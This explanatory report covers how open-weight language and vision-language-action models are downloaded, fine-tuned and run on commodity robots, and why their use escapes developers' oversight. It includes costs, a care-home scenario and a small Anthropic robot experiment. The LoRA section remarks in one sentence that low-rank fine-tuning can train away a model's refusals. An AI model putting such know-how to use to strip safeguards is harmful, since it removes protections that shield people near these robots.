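# Open-Weight Language Models on Commodity Robots, and Why Their Use Is Hard to Regulate

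## Open-weight models, commodity robots and who controls them

Open-weight language models are AI models that anyone can download, alter and run on their own computer. People first used language models to write text and answer questions, but engineers now also use them to direct robots, including mass-produced robots that anyone can buy. Someone who uses an open-weight model to direct such a robot needs no permission from the company that trained the model, and the company will normally never learn of it. Most AI rules and safeguards rest on the assumption that a large company runs its model in its own data centres and can watch what people do with it. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, reviewed the literature on AI policy and found that writers frequently make this assumption without stating it.

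### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. The trained weights hold everything the model has learned.

A model's weights are stored as a file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Users often shrink the file by rounding each weight to fewer digits. Sokhansanj describes models rounded to as little as three bits per weight, which would reduce the same file to less than three gigabytes. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, reminds companies that they also need separate software to load and run the file.

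An "open-weight" model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Many people call these models "open source", but few of them are, because open-source software usually comes with its code and a standard, permissive licence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. Licences also vary, and Cooley has found terms that limit commercial use, cap the volume of use or forbid customers to train a competing model. The missing data matter to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less to someone with a robot, who needs only the weights to run the model or fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller set of data for a new task or machine.

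A proprietary model is one whose developer keeps the weights and offers only access to the model or a locked copy. Some developers offer only a chat application. Others offer an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends requests to the developer's servers, and a few let customers fine-tune a model through the API while the altered weights stay with the developer. For control, the important step is releasing the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the owner of a proprietary model can take this step at any time, but nobody can reverse it.

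Where a model runs is separate from who holds its weights. Local deployment means running the model on a computer the user owns, on or near the robot, with no connection to the developer. Decentralised deployment means that many independent parties use the model without needing the developer's continuing cooperation. The two often coincide, but a firm can also run open weights on rented servers, which is decentralised but not local. This is easier to oversee than a model on a laptop in a back office because, as Sokhansanj observes, data centres have a physical presence.

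### Robots that anyone can program

One way to adapt language models to robots is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot motions. Google DeepMind makes several. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that follows a one-sentence instruction to walk to a table, pick up a watering can and place it in a particular bin on a low shelf. The company announced the model's successor in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Both models are proprietary. SmolVLA, by contrast, is a small model that anyone can download. The review *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that its developers trained it on about 22,900 recorded episodes contributed by robot owners, and that it runs in real time on an ordinary computer processor.

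A commodity robot is a mass-produced or openly designed robot that anyone can buy or build and then program. It differs from a traditional industrial robot more in how it is put to use than in its parts. Specialists design a factory installation around one narrow job, whereas the owner of a commodity robot decides later what it will do. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) treats the pairing of these reusable machines with general AI models as a break with the older practice of building customised robots for narrow tasks. That break is at an early stage. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that most robots at work today still do one thing repeatedly, such as spray-painting cars, and calls the more versatile kind "glitchy".

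### Hosted, built-in and downloaded models

A robot can use a hosted model, which runs on a developer's servers, a built-in model, which is the maker's own and is locked inside the robot, or a downloaded model, whose weights the owner installs from the internet. Anyone standing beside the robot can switch it off in all three cases, but the cases differ in whether anyone further away could do so or would know of a reason to.

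| | Hosted model | Built-in model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On the developer's servers | On the robot, under the maker's lock | On a computer the user owns |
| Who can see the use | The user and the developer | The user, and the maker so far as the robot sends data back | The user |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The maker, and any outsiders it admits | Anyone with a copy |
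| Who can stop the use | The user and the developer | The user, and the maker while the robot stays connected | The user |

Google's planning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is an example of a hosted model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a programmer gives the model a list of the robot's functions, such as walking to a place or moving an arm, and then streams live video to it through Google's API. The model selects the next function, follows the robot's progress and tries again if a step fails. In one demonstration it directs Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack.

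Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can intervene in several ways. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists four for closed models in general: updating the safety filters, watching for patterns of use, revoking a customer's access and shutting the whole system down. This control is limited because, as Tse and colleagues concede, providers have only a narrow view of what their customers are doing. A series of requests to fold towels, for example, may not reveal who owns the towels. The developer may also control only part of the robot's software. ER 2 leaves movement to whatever VLA the programmer has chosen, so a robot could use Google's model for planning and downloaded weights for movement.

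The company that makes a robot with a built-in model usually made the model too. Figure, a humanoid manufacturer, designed its Figure 03 robot around Helix, its proprietary VLA, and gave the robot a fast wireless link through which the entire fleet can upload data for further training. According to OODA Loop's *1X's NEO humanoid gains autonomy with new Redwood AI model*, Figure's competitor 1X runs a model called Redwood entirely on the processor of its home robot, NEO, while a language model elsewhere handles voice commands. 1X also controls who gets a robot, and its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) forbid resale and allow only personal, domestic use. Owners can decline to share data for improving the product, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, so how much data a maker receives depends partly on the customer. A maker also can't update a robot's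 software or shut it down remotely while the robot is offline.

A developer can give up much of its control over a model without publishing it. In June 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a VLA that runs on the robot without a network connection, and made it available only to developers who had signed up to a "trusted tester" programme. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device* confirms that these testers may fine-tune the model, and 50 to 100 demonstrations can be enough to teach it a new task. The July 2026 version typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, and Parada lists the SO101, a small arm of open design, among the machines on which it has worked. Testers can therefore do much of what a downloaded model would allow, but Google knows who they are and could exclude a careless one from the next release.

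Developers cannot control how people use downloaded weights. A user can get the file from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, fine-tune the model if they wish, and run it offline. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's machine. The hosting site can take the file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues checked whether an existing framework for managing the risks of advanced models suits open-weight models, and found that many of its procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. Their own framework does not rely on these powers. This is a notable admission because Z.AI, which wrote the new framework with the safety organisation Concordia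 AI, develops and releases models itself.

There are still good reasons to want a downloaded model. A robot that works in bedrooms films people at their most private, and if the model runs locally, the footage need never leave the building. Sokhansanj gives confidentiality in healthcare as one of the main motives for running models locally, and adds that no provider can then raise the price, change the terms or discontinue the service. But Cooley warns companies that whoever runs the model becomes responsible for access controls, monitoring, security repairs and safeguards against bad output. A hospital group may have staff for that, but a firm of five people probably does not.

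### A robot in a care home

Rachman and colleagues imagine a government that, in 2036, sends humanoids into overcrowded care homes to make beds, collect laundry and bring residents water for their pills. A small firm could do something more modest with existing technology. Suppose it buys the programmable version of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The firm downloads a model's weights, installs them on a computer that travels with the robot, and contracts with a care home to have the robot tidy residents' rooms.

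Several parties helped supply or operate that robot. A model developer, perhaps on another continent, trained the model and published its weights. A hosting service stores the weights. An adapter, say a university laboratory, fine-tuned the model on recordings of household chores and uploaded the result. Unitree made the robot and a dealer sold it. The small firm is the installer, and the care home, whose staff tell the robot which room to do next, is the user.

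Few of these parties have dealt with one another. The firm has contracts with the dealer and the home. It has at most a licence from the developer and the adapter, which one of its employees clicked through. The developer may never have meant the model for robots. The laboratory has not heard of the care home, and Unitree does not necessarily know which model its machine is running. The residents are physically closest to the robot but chose none of this. If the firm had wanted a NEO instead, it would have had to deal with 1X, which supplies both the robot and the model and whose terms rule out use in a care home.

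The software half of this chain has received some study. The non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on it in April 2024, and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* distinguishes model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. Each can do something about misuse. The provider can filter its training data, for example, and the hosting service can refuse to carry models built for a harmful purpose. But they have different knowledge and incentives, and Partnership on AI cites research suggesting that some responsibilities can end up with none of them. With a closed model, one company fills many of these roles, which makes it easier to hold someone accountable but also concentrates control. In the care home the chain is longer, because it also includes the maker, dealer and installer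 of a physical machine.

Combining open-weight models with commodity robots draws attention because the two carry different dangers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for what a model becomes able to do once it has sensors and motors, and notes that familiar faults, such as inventing facts or following trick instructions, may then become physical hazards. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, count bodily injury from malicious use among the risks, and judge that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover the full range. Robots can also cause harm without malicious use. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. In a care home, most of these would be minor, such as dropping a towel,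 but a few might injure a frail person's arm. The weights can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so a fault in the laboratory's version would be present in every robot that runs it, and nobody has a list of those robots. The robots spread less freely because someone has to manufacture, ship and pay for each one.

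## From downloaded weights to a moving robot

A language model outputs text, but a robot's motors need numbers, such as a target angle for every joint, many times a second. The firm that bought a G1 for the care home could use a general language model as a planner, which picks from a list of skills the robot already has, or install a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs the motions directly.

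### A language model as planner

Google's hosted ER 2 is a planner of this kind, picking functions from a programmer's list. A downloaded model can do the same job on the firm's own computer. Ordinary software runs each function the model picks and reports back whether it worked. If a care worker asks for the laundry from room 12, the G1 walks there and looks for it. If the search function returns "not found", the model must choose whether to look again, ask someone or give up.

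A language model working only from text cannot tell which steps are possible from where the robot is standing. SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, addressed this by multiplying the language model's probability that a skill was a sensible next step by a second network's estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding at it. If someone asks for a cup and none is within reach, "pick up the cup" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, giving 0.06. "Go to the table" might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot would go to the table. Code as Policies, another Google project from that year, had the model write a short program instead of choosing one skill at a time. A program can contain loops and arithmetic, so it can handle an instruction like "move each cup ten centimetres to the left".

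Newer models process camera images directly, which reduces the need for a separate feasibility network. A few developers also train open models specifically to plan robots' tasks. One such model, *Thinker*, adapts Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers say that general models often confuse points of view and overlook timing. Both faults matter in a robot. For example, if it faces the user, its left is the user's right.

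The robot's skills come from outside the planner. A humanoid usually walks using a motion policy, a network that turns sensor readings into movements and that engineers train mostly in simulation. The planner plays no part in keeping the robot upright, so any model that can fill in function names can replace it, and the firm can check it fairly easily by reading the log of calls afterwards. The robot is also limited to the functions on the list, because the software won't run any others. But the owner writes the list, so it gives the model's developer no control.

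The main drawback is that someone has to supply every skill. An engineer can reasonably program or train "walk to the door" once, but folding a towel is much harder to turn into a fixed routine because the towel lies differently each time. General models are also better at the broad outline of a task than at delicate handling. 中金在线's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra, using a real arm, put blocks in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but rarely fitted puzzle pieces into their slots.

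### What a VLA learns from

Most VLAs start as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. One part of it converts small patches of the image into lists of numbers in the format the language model uses for words, so that the language model can process both together. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a popular base. Its training on pictures and text enables it to identify a cup and interpret a phrase such as "behind the lamp". To pick the cup up, the robot must also judge how far the cup is from the table's edge, from which angle to approach it, and whether the arm will knock over the bottle beside it. The Chinese technology report *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (电科技, 2026) calls the difference between these abilities the "grounding gap".

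Developers close the gap with demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands, along with a sentence describing the task. Training then adjusts the weights until the model outputs roughly the same commands when given the images and the sentence. Recording is slow. Unitree used about 2,500 hours of demonstrations for its latest model, which would take one robot more than 100 days of nonstop operation to produce, according to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

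The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) trained its VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, on about 200 million time steps of robot data, including 338 hours of taking apart Lego and 400 hours of folding towels. It mixed in more than 80 million examples of images with text, because a model trained only on robot data tends to lose what it learned earlier about pictures and language. Its successor used far more data. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi first trained that model on over 100,000 hours of UMI data, which people record with a hand-held gripper and a camera instead of a robot. More than 10,000 further hours came from various robot bodies. Xiaomi released the model openly in August 2026, with tools for further training on a real robot.

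The weights the care-home firm downloads already contain what the model learned from 100,000 hours of recordings, which the firm could never collect itself.

### Action tokens and flow matching

A VLA normally outputs a block of actions at once, called a chunk, covering perhaps the next second. Some public recordings of the G1 cover 29 joint movements, so at 30 actions a second, one second of motion takes 870 numbers.

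One solution is to represent motion as tokens, the small units in which language models output text. A developer can divide each joint's range into steps and assign a token to each step, so that the model predicts motions just as it predicts words. But outputting 870 tokens one after another is slow, so developers compress the motion first. Unitree uses residual vector quantisation, which replaces each stretch of motion with the number of the closest entry in a table of typical movements. A second table encodes the remaining error, a third encodes the error after that, and so on. A few tokens can then represent a long movement, with some loss of precision.

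Other VLAs keep the numbers continuous and use an additional network, the action head or action expert, to generate them. A developer could simply train this network to come as close as possible to the demonstrations, but this goes wrong when people have done the same task in different ways. If half of them moved the arm to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average of their motions runs straight into the vase. Flow matching avoids the problem by training the network to turn random noise into a plausible motion a little at a time. In its common form, training minimises this loss:

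$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(A_\tau,\tau,o)-(A-\epsilon)\,\big\|^2,\qquad A_\tau=(1-\tau)\,\epsilon+\tau A$$

Here $A$ is a block of actions from a demonstration, and $\epsilon$ is a block of random numbers of the same size. The fraction $\tau$, which the computer picks at random between 0 and 1, sets how much of each goes into the mixture $A_\tau$. The observation $o$ consists of the camera images, the instruction and the current joint positions. The network $v_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, has to output $A-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real motion. The double bars with the small 2 add up the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of $\tau$.

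For example, suppose the demonstrator moved one joint to 0.8 and the random number is −0.2. The right direction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. At $\tau=0.25$ the mixture is 0.05, and moving from there at a speed of 1.0 for the remaining 0.75 arrives at exactly 0.8. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration, so the computer starts from pure noise and takes short steps, often about ten, each in the direction the network outputs. Depending on the noise, the arm goes left or right of the vase, and seldom into it.

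Xiaomi trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in two stages. It first trained the Qwen base to output several candidate motions and score them. It then kept the base's weights fixed while training a new action head from scratch with a flow-matching loss. The finished model has 4.7 billion parameters.

### Memory and delay

To run such a model next to the robot, the firm first needs enough memory. The table lists the number of parameters multiplied by bytes per parameter for four VLAs, at 16 bits (two bytes) and after rounding to 4 bits (half a byte). The model sizes come from the developers and from Hugging Face, which hosts models and makes robot software.

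| Model | Vision-language base | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVO1 | InternVL3-1B | 0.77 billion | 1.5 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.7 billion | 9.4 GB | 2.4 GB |
| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | Qwen3-VL-4B | 6 billion | 12 GB | 3 GB |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | Qwen2.5-VL | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |

Running a model takes some working memory on top of this, but a 24 GB gaming graphics card still has room for any of these models. The 4-bit versions would fit on much smaller computers. However, rounding the weights so coarsely may make the motions less accurate, and the firm would have to test that on the robot.

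Speed is the other constraint. A block of $H$ actions at $f$ actions per second lasts $H/f$ seconds, and the computer must finish the next block before the current one ends. Suppose Xiaomi-Robotics-0 takes 80 milliseconds to compute a block on a consumer graphics card, and the robot carries out 30 actions a second. A block of 30 actions then lasts one second, so there is plenty of time. On a computer 20 times slower, each block would take 1.6 seconds to compute, and the robot would stand still for 0.6 seconds between blocks. Smaller models can be faster. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* reports 40 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, for a model with two billion active parameters.

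To avoid pauses, Xiaomi computes the next block while the robot is carrying out the current one. The robot gets through 2.4 actions in the 80 milliseconds this takes, so the software commits to the next three, which last 100 milliseconds, and the new block has to continue smoothly from them. But because successive actions are usually similar, the model can score well in training by continuing the committed actions and ignoring the camera. To counter this, Xiaomi randomly hides some of the committed actions during training and prevents the later part of each block from drawing on them.

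Executing actions in blocks also makes the robot slower to react, and faster computing only partly fixes this. Every action in a block is based on images the robot captured before the block began. If the robot carries out a full second of motion before switching to a new block, the last actions are based on images more than a second old, which is enough time for a resident to put a hand in the way.

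### Fine-tuning for one robot

The downloaded model was probably never trained with this robot's cameras, its grippers or the care home's laundry baskets, so the firm or a laboratory will usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations. Xiaomi needed 20 hours of recordings to train its model to put earbuds into their charging case. The robot then packed three sets in a row without a failure.

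Changing every weight takes much more memory than running the model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each weight it changes, because it stores the correction and some running averages as well as the weight itself. A model with six billion weights therefore needs 96 GB, far more than a consumer graphics card holds.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, reduces the load by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. A network stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA replaces $W$ with $W+BC$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $C$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number of trained weights falls from $d\times k$ to $r\times(d+k)$. With 4,096 rows and columns and $r=16$, it falls from about 16.8 million to 131,072, or 0.8% of the original.

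At the same ratio, a model with six billion parameters would have about 47 million weights to train. Training them would take less than 1 GB of memory, plus 12 GB for the frozen weights and some room for intermediate results. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) gives figures in this range for MolmoAct2, an open VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, which takes about 12 GB to run and can be fine-tuned with low-rank methods on a single 24 GB card. The trained weights fit in a file of about 94 MB, which people can share separately from the model. The method works equally well for training away a model's refusals.

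### The software between model and motors

Until recently, connecting a model to a robot meant writing new code for each combination. LeRobot, a free library from Hugging Face, replaces much of that work. Its basic program is a loop that reads the camera images and joint positions, has the model select an action, and sends that action to the robot. The library handles the details of each machine, so the loop looks the same for a table-top arm as for a humanoid. Supported robots include the SO-100, Koch and OpenARM arms, the wheeled LeKiwi, and the humanoids Reachy 2 and Unitree G1. Owners of other robots can write their own connecting code.

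The loop never contacts the model's developer, and it has no step that checks whether the action is a good idea. Any limit on force or speed has to come from the robot's motors and built-in software, or from code the owner adds.

Version 0.6.0, which Hugging Face released in July 2026, added MolmoAct2 and GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's open model for many kinds of robot. GR00T combines a two-billion-parameter vision-language base, adapted from Qwen3-VL, with a flow-matching head. An owner of an SO-100 or SO-101 arm can download a version of MolmoAct2 ready for that arm and start it with one command that specifies the cameras, a task such as "pick up the red cube" and a time limit. Owners without a graphics card can rent one for training by adding one option to the command. A companion program called LeLab lets owners do the whole procedure in a web browser, though so far only for the SO-101.

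The same release added models that learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. The idea is that a model able to predict a cup tipping over may choose a better way to grasp it. Prediction takes a lot of computing power. LingBot-VA generates video of the expected future along with the actions, and needs a graphics card with 24 to 32 GB of memory. VLA-JEPA predicts only during training, and drops that part of the network when the robot runs. Hugging Face acknowledges that it is still unclear whether prediction improves robots.

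### A robot maker's own open model

Unitree makes the G1 and also publishes models for it, so a user can get both the robot and the weights from one company. In September 2025 it released a model that predicts how a scene will change, and in January 2026 it released a VLA, UnifoLM-VLA-0. By the end of May 2026 it had also put dozens of datasets of robot recordings on Hugging Face. Several cover tasks that would suit the care home, such as making a bed, putting clothes into a washing machine and picking up medicine.

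On 10 September 2026 Unitree announced UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, in which WLA stands for "world-language-action". Unitree built it in three steps. It started by training Qwen3-VL-4B on more than five million examples of spatial reasoning, such as pointing to an object in an image, predicting a path or answering a question about several views of a room. The resulting model, UnifoLM-ER-1, outperformed the other open models in Unitree's comparison on seven of 16 tests. 电科技 cautions that the comparison was not uniform, because the scores came from different technical reports, papers and test runs.

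Unitree then taught the model to predict what a movement would change. Software compared images from before and after a movement, found the regions where something had moved, and compressed those regions into tokens. When a robot folds a towel, most of the room stays the same, so the model predicts only what happens to the towel and the patch of table beneath it. In the same step, the model learned three synchronized streams of action tokens, one for the position of the grippers or hands, one for the joints inside them, and one for the lower body. This lets it coordinate a bend at the waist with the closing of a hand.

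Tokens are too coarse for motors, which need smooth commands, so the final step added an action head that outputs continuous motion. The complete model has six billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 hours of recordings of real robots. More than 500 of those hours come from HIW-500, a public collection that shows people remotely operating G1s in real homes.

One set of weights covers 64 tasks, 54 at a table and ten that use the whole body. In one of the whole-body tasks, the robot walks to a coffee table, picks up a plastic bottle and bends down to drop it into a rubbish bag. It then passes the bag from one hand to the other, walks to a pedal bin, steps on the pedal and holds the lid open while it drops the bag in. Most of the tasks are household chores, and many are what the firm promised the care home.

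Unitree was releasing the code, model and data in stages, as 中金在线 wrote on the day of the announcement. 新浪科技's *宇树科技：通用人形基础模型全面开源，代码、模型、数据集将开放* (2026) reported that day that all three were being opened together. By 14 September, according to 电科技, people could download the spatial-reasoning model, the weights of the main network and two datasets. The weights of the complete base model and the fine-tuning code were due later. The main network predicts changes and action tokens, but anyone who wanted the whole system would have had to wait or train their own action head. Unitree had released the earlier VLA faster, publishing its weights and the code for training and running it on a single day (Unitree, 2026).

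The launch coverage also says little about the licence. 电科技 tells researchers to comply with it but doesn't name it. For the January model, Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) specifies CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which lets people copy and alter the work for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and publish any altered versions on the same terms. HIW-500 has the looser CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. If Unitree chose the non-commercial licence again, a firm could still use the model in a robot that tidies a care home for a fee, but it would probably breach the licence.

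### Where the chain breaks

A model that works on one robot may be useless on another. It outputs positions for particular joints, and a six-joint arm can't carry out commands meant for a humanoid's waist. Even two arms of the same design can differ in camera position or in which joint angle counts as zero, so the ready-made MolmoAct2 includes a correction for calibration. Training on many robot bodies helps, and WLA-1.0 can control a two-finger gripper and several kinds of five-finger hand. But Unitree tested all 64 tasks on its own G1, and 电科技 found no figures for other makers' robots.

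Even on the right robot, a model has similar trouble in an unfamiliar room. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told the 2026 World Robot Conference that many models can reach 100% success in a fixed setting with enough data, but that the rate drops sharply when the objects or surroundings change slightly. 金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026) reports that Wang, whose company sells the robots, considers this the field's biggest bottleneck. A demonstration video filmed in the room where the developer collected its data is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot will work in room 12.

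Developers can test for this weakness in simulation before deploying a robot. LeRobot includes LIBERO-plus, a set of about 10,000 altered versions of simulated tasks in which the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction changes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 already succeeds at 98.7% of the original LIBERO tasks, so the altered versions are more informative. But friction, materials and light differ between simulation and the real world, so a motion that works in simulation may fail to grip an object on a real robot.

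Small chances of failure add up over a long task. The rubbish task has about nine steps. If the robot succeeded at each step 95% of the time, and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete the whole task only about 63% of the time. A planner can help by detecting that a step has failed and ordering another try, so an owner may want to run one on top of a VLA. But the planner has to detect the failure from the same cameras, and a second try can't undo a mistake like knocking over a glass of water.

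Wang's standard for a real breakthrough is a robot that completes 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places after a single spoken or written instruction. Wang expects this to take two or three years at best and five to ten at worst. Until then, the usual remedy is to collect more data where the robot will work. LeRobot has a mode for this in which a person watches the robot, presses a key or foot pedal when something goes wrong, and takes over by remote control. The software marks the correction and saves it for the next round of fine-tuning. In the care home, someone from the firm would have to stand in residents' bedrooms and record these corrections until the robot could work without them.

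## What these robots cost and what they can do

A robot arm that runs a downloaded model costs about $300 if the owner already has a gaming computer, and a basic humanoid costs about as much as a small car. The table gives entry prices for five common machines.

| Robot | What it is | Entry price |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | Table-top arm that the owner assembles | About $230 in parts for a pair |
| Unitree Go2 | Four-legged robot | $1,600 at launch |
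| Unitree R1 | Small humanoid | 39,900 yuan ($5,900) at launch |
| Unitree G1 | Larger humanoid | 99,000 yuan ($16,000 abroad) at launch |
| Unitree G1+ | Version of the G1 | 95,000 yuan (about $13,600) |

The dollar figure for the G1+ assumes seven yuan to the dollar. Shipping and tax are extra. The US import ban makes some of these robots harder for Americans to get. Owners usually build SO-101 arms in pairs so that a person can move one by hand to record demonstrations while the other copies it.

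Owners can't always program the cheapest version of a Unitree robot. Unitree has reserved official programming access on the Go2 and G1 for education versions, and dealers have typically charged $40,000 or more for the education G1. Hands with separate fingers can add thousands of dollars. A buyer would need to check what the G1+ includes before treating it as a cheap substitute.

### The price of training

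Training a small VLA can cost less than the robot's cameras. The start-up Verapulse trained one with about 0.56 billion parameters in roughly 7.5 hours on a single RTX 5090 graphics card in a home office. *PulseVLA-LIBERO* puts the electricity used at a few kilowatt-hours and its cost at well under $10. That is plausible, since a card drawing 575 watts for 7.5 hours uses 4.3 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

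The run was cheap because Verapulse trained only a sixth of the model. It took an existing vision-language model from Hugging Face, kept those weights fixed, and trained a new action head of about 97.5 million parameters. Training took about 16 GB of GPU memory. Somebody else had already paid to train the vision-language model, and the $10 doesn't cover failed runs or developing the training software, which Verapulse keeps private.

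The resulting model is usable but not among the best. It succeeded in 81.8% of 400 attempts at the simulated LIBERO tasks, while Xiaomi reports 98.7% for its much larger model. Success ranged from 97% on one group of tasks to 60% on the longest ones. Verapulse has no results from a real robot and says that performance outside LIBERO is unknown. But anyone may use the weights commercially, so a firm could use them as a starting point for its own robot arm.

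### Two complete builds

The table below lists costs for a hobbyist's arm and the care-home firm's humanoid. Apart from the robots' prices, most of the figures are rough estimates. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025 but has often sold for much more, so the estimate for a whole desktop computer with one is $5,000. The humanoid's costs include a laptop with an RTX 4090, which researchers used with a G1 in one of the tests described below.

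| Item | Table-top arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $230 | $13,600 |
| Extra cameras | $60 | None |
| Computer | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Recording demonstrations | Owner's own time | $600 |
| Training | $10 | $100 |
| Total | $5,300 | $17,800 |

The $600 is for 20 hours of recording at $30 an hour, and Xiaomi needed the same number of hours for its earbud task. This covers one task in one setting, and the firm would have to pay again for many of the other tasks on its list. If the firm needs the education version of the G1, which costs $40,000, the total rises to $44,200, which still doesn't include hands with fingers.

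The model weights are free to download for both builds. The computer is the largest expense for the arm, so a hobbyist who already owns a suitable gaming computer would spend only about $300. The robot itself is most of the cost of the humanoid build, but a year's wages for its supervisor would probably exceed the robot's price.

### Who buys humanoids

More than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, reported on 4 December in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) had forecast more than 50,000 for the full year. Reaching that total would take about 12,000 more shipments in the fourth quarter.

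The count for the first half was just over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. AGIBOT, a Chinese company, shipped about 9,700, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000, or nearly 40 a day. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that AGIBOT's share fell from 43% to 28.8% in the third quarter, as its competitor UBTECH rose to third place.

Other counts differ considerably. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the same half-year. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) concludes that nobody knows the exact number. In all the counts, shipments grew quickly and most of the robots came from China.

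Few of these robots do housework. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the recording of training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, for example in shops, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. But TechNode puts the share in industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two may be sorting the same robots differently, since a humanoid rented to dance at a shop opening could count as either entertainment or commercial use. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

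The G1 is Unitree's main humanoid and sells particularly well to research and education buyers, who are the most likely to install their own model. Shipment figures can't show how many have done so.

### Programming an unfamiliar robot

For someone with no robotics training, connecting a computer to a robot and writing its control software used to be harder than buying one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how much of the necessary expertise a language model could supply. In August 2025 it randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Both teams had one day to make a Go2 fetch a beach ball, but only one could use Claude.

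The teams first used the manufacturer's hand-held controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed.

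Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect to a Go2, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed one false claim, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was faster, though, at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

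That team also nearly caused an accident. It told its robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

The experiment was very small, with two teams working for one day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so half of them were working without a familiar tool, which may have exaggerated the difference. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

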